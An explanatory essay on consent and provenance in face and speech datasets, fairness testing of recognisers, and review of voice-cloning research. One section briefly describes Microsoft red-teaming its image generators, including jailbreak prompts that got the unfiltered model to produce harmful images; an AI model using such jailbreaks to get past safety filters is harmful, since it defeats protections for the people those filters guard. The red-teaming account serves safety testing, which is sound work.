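Microsoft scraped the web for photographs to build its best-known face dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, and had doubts about it only later. Its researchers published the dataset in 2016 as a challenge to people building face recognition systems. From a longer list of well-known people, they took the 100,000 names that appeared most often on the web and used search engines to find around 100 pictures of each person, about 10 million in total. They didn't ask the people in the photographs, many of whom were journalists, academics or activists who were not especially famous.

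The researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated how Microsoft had collected the images and how others were using them. Microsoft took the dataset offline in April 2019, after publishing its AI principles. According to *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), the company gave a reason only when a journalist asked in June, saying that "the research challenge is over". Researchers who read this would not have learned that there was anything wrong with using the images.

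Many researchers kept using these datasets. Peng and colleagues listed datasets and models derived from MS-Celeb-1M and two similar collections, and examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. In a 20% sample, they found that papers published in 2020 had used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. The total for that year was therefore probably around 270, and could be higher because they couldn't find every derivative.

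The withdrawal failed partly because copies remained available. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reported that people were still downloading the dataset from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. Peng and colleagues also found it on Archive.org, along with five derived datasets that contained the original images.

Trained models were an even bigger loophole. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M had allowed only non-commercial research and had prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories containing models trained on the dataset, and 18 of the repositories had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could download one of these models and build a product on it without handling any of the photographs. It isn't clear that this would break Microsoft's licence, which didn't specify how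 it applied to trained models. When programmers asked about similar cases on discussion sites, one person replied that more or less everyone assumes data licences don't cover models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues treat such replies as anecdotes and suggest that dataset creators write explicit terms for models.

The history of DukeMTMC, a Duke University dataset of people on surveillance video, gives some reason to doubt that a franker explanation from Microsoft would have helped. One of the dataset's creators apologised in June 2019 and admitted breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, yet papers from 2020 in the same sample used the dataset or its derivatives 73 times, more often than MS-Celeb-1M. However, many users may never have seen the apology, because it did not appear in any official channel. A notice on the download page,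 together with a conference rule against using withdrawn datasets, would have been a fairer test.

Destroying every copy of an old dataset would also be a mistake, because researchers sometimes need to examine it to understand the systems trained on it. *An Ethical Highlighter* recommends that creators of sensitive datasets review each request for access, which would let them help these researchers while turning away others. But this only works if they review requests from the beginning.

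### IBM's Diversity in Faces

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of nearly a million photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer to people of different ages, genders and skin colours. IBM took the photographs from a much larger collection that Yahoo had assembled from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features, and estimates of the person's age and gender.

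The photographers had published the pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. In March 2019, NBC News reported that neither the photographers nor the people they had photographed knew that IBM was using the pictures for face recognition research. IBM said that anyone could ask to have a picture removed. This was very hard to do, because IBM required people to identify their own pictures but hadn't published a list of the photographs. In 2020, people from Illinois sued the company under the state's biometric privacy law.

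IBM's principle that data belongs to its creator does little to protect the people pictured, because the photographers had licensed their pictures. A wedding guest in the background of a photo neither created it nor agreed to its use. Xiang and colleagues say that many dataset developers wrongly think a Creative Commons licence resolves privacy concerns. Diversity in Faces also shows that a team can violate one principle while trying hard to follow another, since IBM collected these faces to promote fairness.

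### What it cost Sony to ask first

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony published in *Nature* in November 2025, is probably the most thorough attempt so far to collect images of people properly. It contains photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and developers can use it to check whether their vision systems work equally well for different groups.

Sony hired outside companies to recruit participants, who took new pictures of themselves or sent in old ones. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the recruiters' invitation had to state the purpose of the project and the range of pay. It also had to explain that the images would become public and that someone might misuse them for deepfakes or catfishing (using another person's pictures to deceive people online). Everyone in the published pictures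 had to sign a consent form, including friends who posed with the participant. Sony used software to paint over passers-by in the background, and staff then checked every image by hand.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to handle withdrawal requests within 30 days. It removes the pictures, uploads a new version of the dataset and emails everybody who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Sony knows whom to email because it keeps a record of the people who accept its terms of use, which they must do before downloading. Microsoft had no such record for MS-Celeb-1M once copies had spread to file-sharing sites. Sony still depends on users to delete the old version. Participants also had to accept that withdrawing would not affect any software that others had already developed with their pictures.

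The median participant earned 12 times the applicable minimum wage. That is generous, but it could make the offer hard to refuse, since more than 70% of the images come from lower-middle-income countries. Still, it seems much better than paying people nothing, as is usual for scraped datasets.

FHIBE has some odd gaps. Africa accounts for 44.7% of the images and Europe for only 4.4%, and older people are underrepresented. Participants had to pass a short English test. Sony also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of state privacy laws. If so, a dataset made with great care to protect people leaves out residents of some of the places with the strongest protection. Sony did include people in the European Union, which also has strict privacy law, so such laws don't make exclusion inevitable.

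Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and published roughly a third of them. It spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and the data platform. The total was about $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times over two to three years.

A large company can easily afford a test set at $10.75 per image, but a billion training images at that price would cost more than $10 billion. This comparison is rough because many training images don't show people and the price would surely fall with practice. Sony doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and its terms forbid using FHIBE to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. FHIBE therefore undermines the excuse that testing for bias requires scraped faces, but it doesn't show that a company could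 train a large image generator using only images collected with consent.

### Where speech recordings come from

In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers on audio AI from May 2023 to May 2024 and identified 175 datasets. Of the 80 speech datasets, 24% came from scraping, compared with 36% of the music datasets. They judged that 20% of the speech datasets probably infringed copyright, an estimate they call conservative.

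A few sources supply most of the recordings. The speech datasets total about 574,000 hours, of which about 400,000 are in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, and 100,000 are in a set of podcasts that Spotify has since removed from public access. LibriVox and datasets derived from it appear in 35 of the 59 speech papers. Some of those datasets were built from other derived datasets, so a researcher may be three steps removed from the volunteer who read the book aloud.

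Politicians who speak in parliament expect the public to listen, and LibriVox volunteers expect strangers to use their recordings, unlike a private person whose holiday video ends up in a training set. But agreeing to have an audience isn't the same as agreeing to train software that can speak. Agnew and colleagues conclude that the creators of much of the material in audio datasets generally probably did not know about or consent to its use.

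Permission can also concern a whole community. Agnew and colleagues mention that Māori people have accused OpenAI of training Whisper, its speech recogniser, on recordings of their language without permission. The model then transcribed the language badly. Each speaker's consent might not have been enough, because the objection was partly about who decides what happens to the language.

The audit has a large gap, through no fault of the auditors. The researchers who used the 77 proprietary datasets it found had not released 61 of them, often without giving a reason. Companies build many of their speech products on private recordings, so the 24% figure may be a poor guide to their practices. Withholding the data can be the right decision, since publishing people's voices creates its own risks, but outsiders then have to take the company's word about consent.

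There are consented alternatives. Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice read sentences aloud on a website and donate the recordings. The result is nearly 100 times as large as VCTK, the speech dataset that appeared in the most papers in the audit. Meta's Casual Conversations consists of videos of people who agreed to take part, and developers can use it to test both speech and vision systems. Xiang and colleagues compared its two versions with FHIBE:

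| Dataset | People | Images or videos | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v1 | 3,011 | 45,186 | All from North America |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | 26,467 | About half from Asia and Oceania, 42.5% from Latin America |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | 44.7% from Africa, 40.6% from Asia and Oceania |

Casual Conversations has more people than FHIBE, but most of them face the camera indoors. Xiang and colleagues also criticize the dataset's second version for giving no details of how Meta obtained consent. Meta may have obtained proper consent and not documented how, but users of the dataset cannot tell.

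### What disclosure rules add

Until recently, a company could release an image generator and say almost nothing about its training data. When Microsoft announced MAI-Image-1 in October 2025, it mentioned "rigorous data selection", but heise online's *MAI-Image-1* noted that the data itself remained unknown. Microsoft later prepared its data summary for California's law.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them, as the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets out. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A speech recogniser or face matcher that does only one job would probably not count as general-purpose, so many systems that handle voices and faces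 fall outside the rule.

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) describes the data used for a successor to MAI-Image-1. Microsoft used more than a billion images. Some came from private deals, and others were collected between February 2024 and May 2026 by Bingbot, the crawler Microsoft also uses for its search engine. Microsoft paid "special attention" to images of people, including portraits and full-body shots. It did not use data from customers' use of its products. The crawled images came disproportionately from a handful of large social platforms and image hosts, which Microsoft doesn't name.

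Microsoft also says that it left out websites that had opted out of AI training. It checks a file called robots.txt, in which the owner of a site can tell crawlers to stay away. This protects publishers but does very little for the people in the pictures. If a woman's friend posts a photograph of her on a social platform, the platform decides what goes in robots.txt. She can't edit the file and may not know about the photograph. The summary gives her no way to find out whether Microsoft used it.

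These summaries are supposed to help people like her. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note that one stated aim is to let people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. They also developed a way to grade the summaries, which the AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) applies to the one for an earlier Microsoft model in the series. Microsoft got 70% (C+) for transparency but only 46% (D+) for usefulness, so a company can evidently fill in most of the form without telling people much that they can act on.

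Microsoft did publish a summary of its training data, but in December 2025 Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported in 2026, before enforcement began, that only four providers had published any summaries, all for small or open-source models. The EU's disclosure rule also lets companies disclose less about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* explains. Microsoft says its own licensing deals are confidential.

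### Checking whether a dataset claim is true

The easiest way to check a company's claims about its data is to compare what it says in different places. Microsoft had described the data behind its MAI models as "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reported that, according to the technical paper, Microsoft had also used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Anyone who read the paper could discover this without access to the data.

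It also helps to follow cross-references. In the summary for MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft says it filtered the pictures from social platforms "as described in Section 3.2". The only sentence on the subject in that section says that Microsoft follows applicable laws and best practices to avoid or remove illegal content. It doesn't explain how the filter treats a private person's portrait.

If a team says its data is licensed, an auditor should ask who signed the licence and trace the files back to whoever made the original recordings or photographs. For a derived dataset, the auditor should check every earlier version, because a restriction can be lost between versions, as happened in most of the repositories with models derived from MS-Celeb-1M. If the trail ends at a website's terms of service, the team may have permission only from the website.

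To check a claim of consent, the auditor should read the wording people saw on the day they signed and, if the team is training a model, confirm that it mentions AI training. They can then pick files at random and ask for the matching signatures. If the auditor checks 300 images from a dataset of 10,000 and finds a valid form for every one, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images lack a form. The dataset could still include nearly 100 images of people who never agreed.

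A signature doesn't prove that the right person signed. Somebody could copy a stranger's photographs from the web, submit them as their own and collect the payment. To check for this, Sony ran its images through a reverse image search, which looks for the same picture elsewhere online. Hutiri and Hoag admit that such searches are not fully accurate for pictures of people. A match doesn't prove fraud either, because Sony accepted old photographs, which participants might have posted themselves.

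An auditor can best check a promise about withdrawal by arranging for a few participants to ask for deletion, waiting 30 days and downloading the dataset again. The auditor should also ask some people who downloaded the earlier version whether they got the email and what they did about it. Then the auditor could search file-sharing sites for the deleted pictures. If the pictures turn up there, they are still circulating, even though the company may have done exactly what it promised.

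## Testing a speech or vision system before release

Once a team has trained a system on its data, it needs to know the right answers to count the system's mistakes. These are fairly easy to establish for speech recognition, because two people who listen to the same clear recording will mostly agree on the words. They are much harder to establish for software meant to detect anger in a face.

### Whether the output means anything

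Microsoft's 2022 Standard sets a goal that every AI system be "fit for purpose", meaning that it solves the problem it was built for. The team developing a system documents how it will solve the problem behind each intended use. For each model, the team explains how well the inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for, and why the results might not carry over to new people or places. The team then sets release criteria for accuracy and for particular types of error, runs the tests, and gives customers evidence that the system suits each use.

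Suppose a team pays people to label 50,000 photographs of faces as angry, sad or happy, and trains a classifier that matches their labels 95% of the time. The labellers never asked anyone in the photographs how they felt, so the classifier has learned to predict what strangers would guess. If a woman frowns when she concentrates, the strangers will label her angry, and so will the classifier. The 95% score doesn't measure whether she is angry.

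On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features of its face service that were meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. That day, it also began requiring new customers to apply to use face recognition. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the withdrawn features. Features that find a face in a picture, or report blur, glasses or the angle of the head, remained available to everyone.

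Microsoft explained that scientists do not agree on a definition of "emotions", that inferences from facial expressions may not hold across uses, regions and demographic groups, and that the technology heightens privacy concerns. The first two reasons concern validity, and more training data would not supply the missing definition. The company promised to carefully review every system intended to infer emotions, whether or not it uses faces. A team that wants to detect frustration in callers' voices would have to answer the same objections.

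The risk of misuse is a better reason than doubts about validity for dropping the other classifiers. A man either has a beard or doesn't, so a beard detector can be valid. But Microsoft warned that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept the classifiers for applications such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The exception makes sense with regard to misuse, since a blind person who wants to know whether a friend is smiling isn't using the result to deny anyone a service. But the classifiers are no more accurate for blind users, who may be less able than sighted people to notice when the app wrongly says that a friend looks angry.

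### Choosing groups and measures

Speech recognition and face matching have fairly clear right answers, so a team can test for the fairness goal by comparing error rates across groups. The team first has to choose the groups. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, lists accent, gender and age as features on which error rates often differ, with children and older adults usually getting worse results than middle-aged adults. Teams also need to check combinations of features. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a comparison of four American dialects in which recognisers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects. Microsoft recommends that teams talk to members of the groups, who may know about problems the engineers would not think to test for.

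The team then needs test recordings with information about the speakers. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) compares three collections. Common Voice has optional details of accent, gender and age, the Edinburgh corpus focuses on accents, and Fair-Speech also covers ethnicity and socio-economic status. For photographs, a team could use FHIBE, Sony's test set of images of people who consented to their use.

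Word error rate is the usual measure for speech recognition, but it gives every word equal weight. If a doctor dictates that a patient is not allergic to penicillin and the recogniser drops "not", the mistake counts the same as a missing "um". A team building a medical product should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

Face matchers need at least two error measures, one for false matches and one for missed matches. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score is above a threshold the developer picks. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. The right balance depends on the use. A person whose phone doesn't recognise them can type a passcode, but a person wrongly matched to a suspect may have to deal with the police. A team should report both error rates for every group, because the same threshold can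 produce many more false matches in some groups than in others.

On any measure, an average over all speakers can hide bad results for some groups. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which tested one recogniser on the whole of Common Voice. Speakers with minority English accents make up so little of that collection that the recogniser could fail badly on them without changing the average much. Microsoft also requires teams to decide which components to test separately. For instance, if the part that detects when someone is talking cuts off people with quiet voices, the recogniser never receives their words.

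### An example with 20,000 words

Suppose a bank wants to transcribe calls from customers in England and Scotland. Before testing its speech recogniser, the bank's team decides that neither group's word error rate may exceed 10% and that the two rates may differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The team then tests the recogniser on 20,000 spoken words from each group.

| Model | English callers | Scottish callers | Gap | Extra errors for Scottish callers |
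|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,200 errors (6.0%) | 2,200 errors (11.0%) | 5.0 points | 83% |
| Retrained | 1,160 errors (5.8%) | 1,700 errors (8.5%) | 2.7 points | 47% |

The original model fails both tests. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have thought the model was comfortably under the ceiling. The team collects more Scottish recordings and retrains the model, and the new version passes both tests.

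The recogniser would still fail a rule that no group's error rate may exceed another's by more than 25%. With English callers at 5.8%, the limit for Scottish callers would be 7.25%, or 1,450 errors, so the team would have to eliminate another 250. But the team could also meet the limit without helping any Scottish caller. If it made the recogniser worse for English callers, so that their error rate rose to 7%, the Scottish callers' 8.5% would be only 21% higher. A team that uses a relative limit should therefore also require that no group's results get worse.

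### Counting speakers as well as words

If mistakes fell at random, a test of 20,000 words would measure the 8.5% error rate to within about 0.4 points. But mistakes cluster by speaker, because an accent that causes mistakes in one sentence will cause them in the next. The accuracy of the result therefore depends more on the number of speakers than on the number of words.

Suppose each group's 20,000 words come from 20 people, and individual speakers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so most are within 5 points of the group's average. The measured gap of 2.7 points then has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 6 points, so the groups might not differ at all, or the gap might be twice the 3-point limit. With 200 speakers per group who say 100 words each, the interval shrinks to between about 1.6 and 3.8 points. That is good evidence of a real gap,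 but the team still can't be sure it is under 3 points.

The groups compared in such tests can be very small. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM, as they were in 2022, on 16 speakers from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers and 20% for African American speakers. The differences between the groups were highly significant even in a statistical model that allowed for differences between speakers. But in a group of four, one speaker whose error rate is 20 points above the others' raises the average by 5 points, as much as the gap between the white and African American speakers.

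Microsoft's Standard does not set a minimum number of speakers or require a confidence interval. A team can therefore pass its fairness test by luck, especially when a group is small. It would be safer, but expensive, to require that the top of the interval, not just the measured gap, stay under the limit. If the bank's team measured a gap of 2.7 points, it would need close to 3,000 speakers in each group to be confident that the true gap was below 3.

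### Explaining the gap that remains

Microsoft limits the fairness goal to differences it could fix by building the system differently. If a gap remains after the redesign, the team can still cite the "justifiable factors" in the Standard, such as background noise or image resolution.

Microsoft found that some errors in its face service that looked like unfairness came from dark or blurry pictures, and it gave customers a tool that flags such pictures. But it also acknowledged that poor image quality "can be unfairly concentrated among demographic groups". People with cheaper phones may send in worse pictures, and people who work in noisy kitchens make noisier calls. If a team subtracts the effect of noise and declares the remaining gap between groups small, those callers still get bad transcripts. The team may be able to fix this by training on noisier recordings.

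A team should at least check that the factor explains the gap. If the factor is noise, the team could compare English and Scottish callers on equally quiet lines. If the gap stays the same size, noise isn't the cause. Two influential audits included checks of this kind.

### Gender Shades and the 2020 speech study

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that labels faces as male or female. This is a different task from face recognition, although people often cite the results as if it were the same. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one existing test set and 86.2% in another. So they built a more balanced one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined the skin types. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services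 from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, and got these error rates:

| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft's system had an error rate of 6.3% overall, 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but it gave the wrong label to about one in five darker-skinned women. Testers couldn't have seen this from the rates for gender or skin color alone, which is a good reason to test combinations of features.

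The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so image quality could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included many people with lighter skin. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, so image quality was evidently not the explanation. Skin colour itself might not have been the cause either, since the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes, hairstyles or ways of dressing.

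In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public criticism made the three companies act, but Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results, so they may have improved too. Companies could also have tuned their software to the test portraits, which were available to download.

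Microsoft's gender classifier was much more accurate when the company withdrew it in 2022 than it had been in 2017, but the improvement hadn't resolved what the classifier was measuring. Buolamwini and Gebru had already complained that none of the companies said whether their software predicted gender identity or biological sex.

Koenecke and colleagues conducted the speech study that embarrassed Microsoft in 2020. They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Speech recognition systems present racial disparities, study finds*. The study's abstract, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre reproduces, describes 19.8 hours of audio from five American cities, with the two groups matched on age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

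To test whether differences in vocabulary or grammar explained the gap, the researchers compared Black and white speakers who had said identical phrases. The gap was just as large, so they concluded that the problem was in the acoustic models, the parts of the recognisers that interpret sounds. This finding is more useful to an engineer than the headline figure because it means the recogniser needs recordings of more voices, and more text would probably not help much.

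### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger models have not closed these gaps. In 2026, Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 by organisations including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. In each of eight datasets of accented English, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between standard southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented English.

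The gap between accents narrowed significantly over time on only two of the eight datasets. On one of those, even the model that handled Vietnamese accents best had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for American speech. For some accents, the error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. The developers may not have noticed, because only 12 of the 61 tests in their technical reports took accents into account. Microsoft requires a new speech model to cut the general error rate by at least 5%, but a model could meet that requirement while getting much worse for one accent.

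These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020. The minority accents mostly belong to people who speak English as a second language, and picking the worst accent in each dataset tends to exaggerate the gap, especially where an accent has few speakers. Microsoft's only entry was WavLM, a model from 2021, so the results don't show how its current products perform. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that scale alone will fix the problem.

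Adding languages to a test set may not improve it much. Microsoft recently helped launch PazaBench, a speech recognition leaderboard that covers 39 African languages. This is valuable for people who speak those languages, but as Metzger and colleagues point out, a test set can cover many languages without accounting for differences in how people speak each one.

*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) covers models that transcribe speech as individual sounds instead of words. In one collection of accents, speakers in the groups labelled "Latino" and "Asian" had the highest error rates. The paper compares groups only within a dataset, because differences between datasets may matter more than differences between people. The bank's team should take the same care, because if its English recordings came from a studio and its Scottish ones from mobile phones,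 the test would largely measure differences in recording equipment.

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) describes a gender classifier for faces whose developers made fairness part of the training objective. This considerably reduced the gaps between age, race and gender groups, while overall accuracy stayed competitive. However, Microsoft no longer supports gender classification for general use, and the result may not carry over to face matching, where Sony's tests with FHIBE still found gaps in 2025.

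### Testing an image generator

People who test image generators mostly look for unacceptable images, because a prompt has no single correct result. Microsoft's 2026 report describes how the company tested two models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, in this way. Microsoft concentrated on explicit violence, nudity and child safety, and removed harmful images from the training data before testing.

It tested MAI-Image-1 in five stages:

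1. Testers tried the raw model without any filters. It produced some harmful images, especially when they used "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
2. They switched on filters that check both the user's request and the finished picture.
3. They ran the filtered system on Microsoft's own collections of hostile prompts. A small share of the images needed a closer look, and the team added more detectors.
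4. They used a public benchmark. The improved filters blocked more images, and Microsoft considered the remaining cases highly ambiguous.
5. They checked for risks to children. The model could put children in a picture when nobody had asked for them, for instance if the prompt mentioned people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

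Testing the raw model first was sensible because the team could then tell how much difference the filters made, and what someone could make if they got past them.

For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft kept the same filters and had people review more than 2,000 images. The reviewers found a "very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The filters blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and Microsoft rated the risk as low.

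The report leaves out nearly all the numbers, including how many prompts Microsoft tried at each stage, what share produced harmful images before and after filtering, how many of the 2,000 images were potentially harmful, and how often the stricter filter blocked innocent requests. These figures matter because image generators run on a huge scale. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful images among the 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 per million pictures. The images also came from private benchmarking, and people trying to make harmful pictures would probably succeed more often.

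Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) is no more precise about safety. A specialist team attacked the model in eight categories of harm, the developers fixed what it found, and the team attacked again. The number of findings "decreased significantly", and most of those left took moderate to high effort to reproduce. But the number of findings depends on how hard the team tried, so it isn't a failure rate. The same card gives a margin of error for how much human raters liked the pictures (a score of 1190, plus or minus 8), but not for safety. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) calls safety "broadly consistent" with the previous version and again gives no rate.

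There may be good reasons to withhold some details. A list of the prompts that worked would help people who want to misuse the model, but a percentage for each category would help them very little.

The report's account of these tests also doesn't mention checking for stereotypes, such as whether the model draws nearly every doctor as a man. The 2022 Standard requires teams to test for stereotyping, demeaning and erasing, but it doesn't require them to set targets, as it does for the other two fairness goals. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced. The company has since added benchmarks for the fair representation of people to an internal testing platform, so it may have run such tests on its image models without describing them.

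### What happens when a system misses a target

In the 2022 Standard, the consequences of a missed target depend on which goal it belongs to. A missed fairness target leads to a redesign and, if that fails, a disclosure to customers. Other goals trigger different steps:

| What the team was testing | What it must do after a miss |
|---|---|
| Whether people can oversee the system and understand its output | Consult the reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it |
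| Whether the system works reliably in the expected conditions | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
| Whether the system is fit for purpose | Stop presenting the use to customers and warn existing ones, close the gap, or discontinue the system |
| Extra quality requirements for a sensitive use | Let the Office of Responsible AI decide how to proceed |

None of these steps automatically blocks a release. The reliability rule is probably the most practical, because it lets a team limit what it claims the system can do. If the bank's recogniser fails on noisy lines, the team can stop listing noisy lines as an intended use. This keeps the documentation accurate, although customers on noisy lines may still use the system.

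The fairness goal also has an odd gap. It requires a team to consult its reviewers after release about any fairness target that the system "no longer" meets, but it doesn't require the team to go back to them when the system misses a target before release. On a literal reading, a recogniser that passed at launch and later slipped gets more scrutiny than one that never passed. An alert reviewer could still object when the team reopens its impact assessment for the next release stage. Microsoft may have changed these rules when it rebuilt the Standard in 2026.

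An automatic bar would have drawbacks too. Teams set their own targets, and if a miss meant cancelling a launch, many would choose targets they were sure to meet. A bar could also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. If the bank's team had adopted the 25% rule, a bar would have blocked the retrained recogniser, and the bank would have kept a model that makes 500 more mistakes in every 20,000 words from Scottish callers. But this argument applies only when the new system replaces a worse one. When a company launches a product for the first time, it can usually wait until the product works for everyone it is meant to serve.

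## Reviewing a research paper and writing its ethics statement

A research paper can help people do harm even if the company never sells the system it describes. A pre-publication review is supposed to catch this while the authors can still change the text. Reviewers first ask what readers could do with the paper that they couldn't do before. If the paper describes a new way to copy voices, they would compare it with the voice cloners that criminals can already get.

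Reviewers then list what someone would still need to misuse the research. A paper isn't a working program, so that person may have to write code, gather training data and rent computers. Another laboratory can do this in a few months. A telephone fraudster probably can't, but could wait for somebody else to post a working version online.

Using that list, the reviewers and authors decide what to change. They can cut a detail that mainly helps people misuse the system, reword a claim about what the system can do, or publish the text but withhold the code, data or model. In the worst case, they can withhold the whole paper. Each of these options has a drawback, because other researchers need the details to check the results and build defences.

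Google has described three of its own reviews in enough detail for outsiders to judge the reasoning.

### The text-to-speech paper

A good synthetic voice once needed hours of recordings from the speaker. In *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (Chen, Assael and colleagues, 2018), researchers at DeepMind and Google first trained a model on recordings of about 2,300 people, so that it learned in general how text becomes speech. They then adjusted it to copy a new speaker's voice with as little as ten seconds of audio. They hoped this would help patients who had lost their voices and had few good recordings of themselves.

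Google's reviewers worried that people would use the voice-copying method to deceive others or get past voice-recognition security systems. They still cleared the paper, mainly because the method needed high-quality recordings, so arbitrary ones from the internet wouldn't work, and because listeners could still tell the copies from the real speaker. They did not clear the paper's code or models.

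The paper supports the claim about listeners. Listeners rated how similar two recordings of a voice sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Copies made from up to five minutes of audio scored 3.75, and real recordings scored 4.30. Chen and colleagues also tested whether speaker-verification software could tell copies from real recordings. On one of the two test sets, the software scored 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the reviewers' point about listeners was a fair answer to the worry about deceiving people, but it didn't address the worry about security systems.

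The only remaining barrier to attacks on those systems was therefore the need for good recordings, and there was little evidence that attackers needed them. Chen and colleagues considered noisy recordings beyond the scope of their paper. They hadn't tested whether a clip from the internet would give a poor copy, though it was reasonable to guess that it would. The paper could hardly settle the reviewers' question about accents either, since one of its two test sets contained only 21 speakers, all American.

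### The same reasoning applied to newer voice cloners

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes Microsoft's VALL-E, which copies a voice from three seconds of audio. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes its successor. Both research teams used recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and asked listeners to rate voice similarity on the same five-point scale.

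| System | Audio from the speaker | Score for copies | Score for real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | 10 seconds | 3.41 | 4.30 |
| Google, 2018 | Up to 5 minutes | 3.75 | 4.30 |
| VALL-E, 2023 | 3 seconds | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| VALL-E 2, 2024 | One clip of 4 to 10 seconds | 4.61 | 4.13 |

The listeners and procedures differed, so comparing scores within each row is safer than comparing them between rows. Still, the gap between copies and real recordings almost disappeared in 2023, and in 2024 the copies scored higher than the real speaker. This can happen because a real person says each sentence a little differently, while the software imitates the one clip it has. Google's argument about listeners would fail for VALL-E 2, at least on clips like these.

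The argument about recording quality is weaker too. If the three-second clip has an echo, VALL-E produces speech with the same echo. A clip from a tiled kitchen might work quite well, and a fake call that seems to come from a kitchen may be more convincing than one that seems to come from a studio. VALL-E had more trouble with a set of speakers with varied accents, where its copies scored 3.81 and real recordings scored 4.29. This suggests that Google's reviewers were right to ask about accents.

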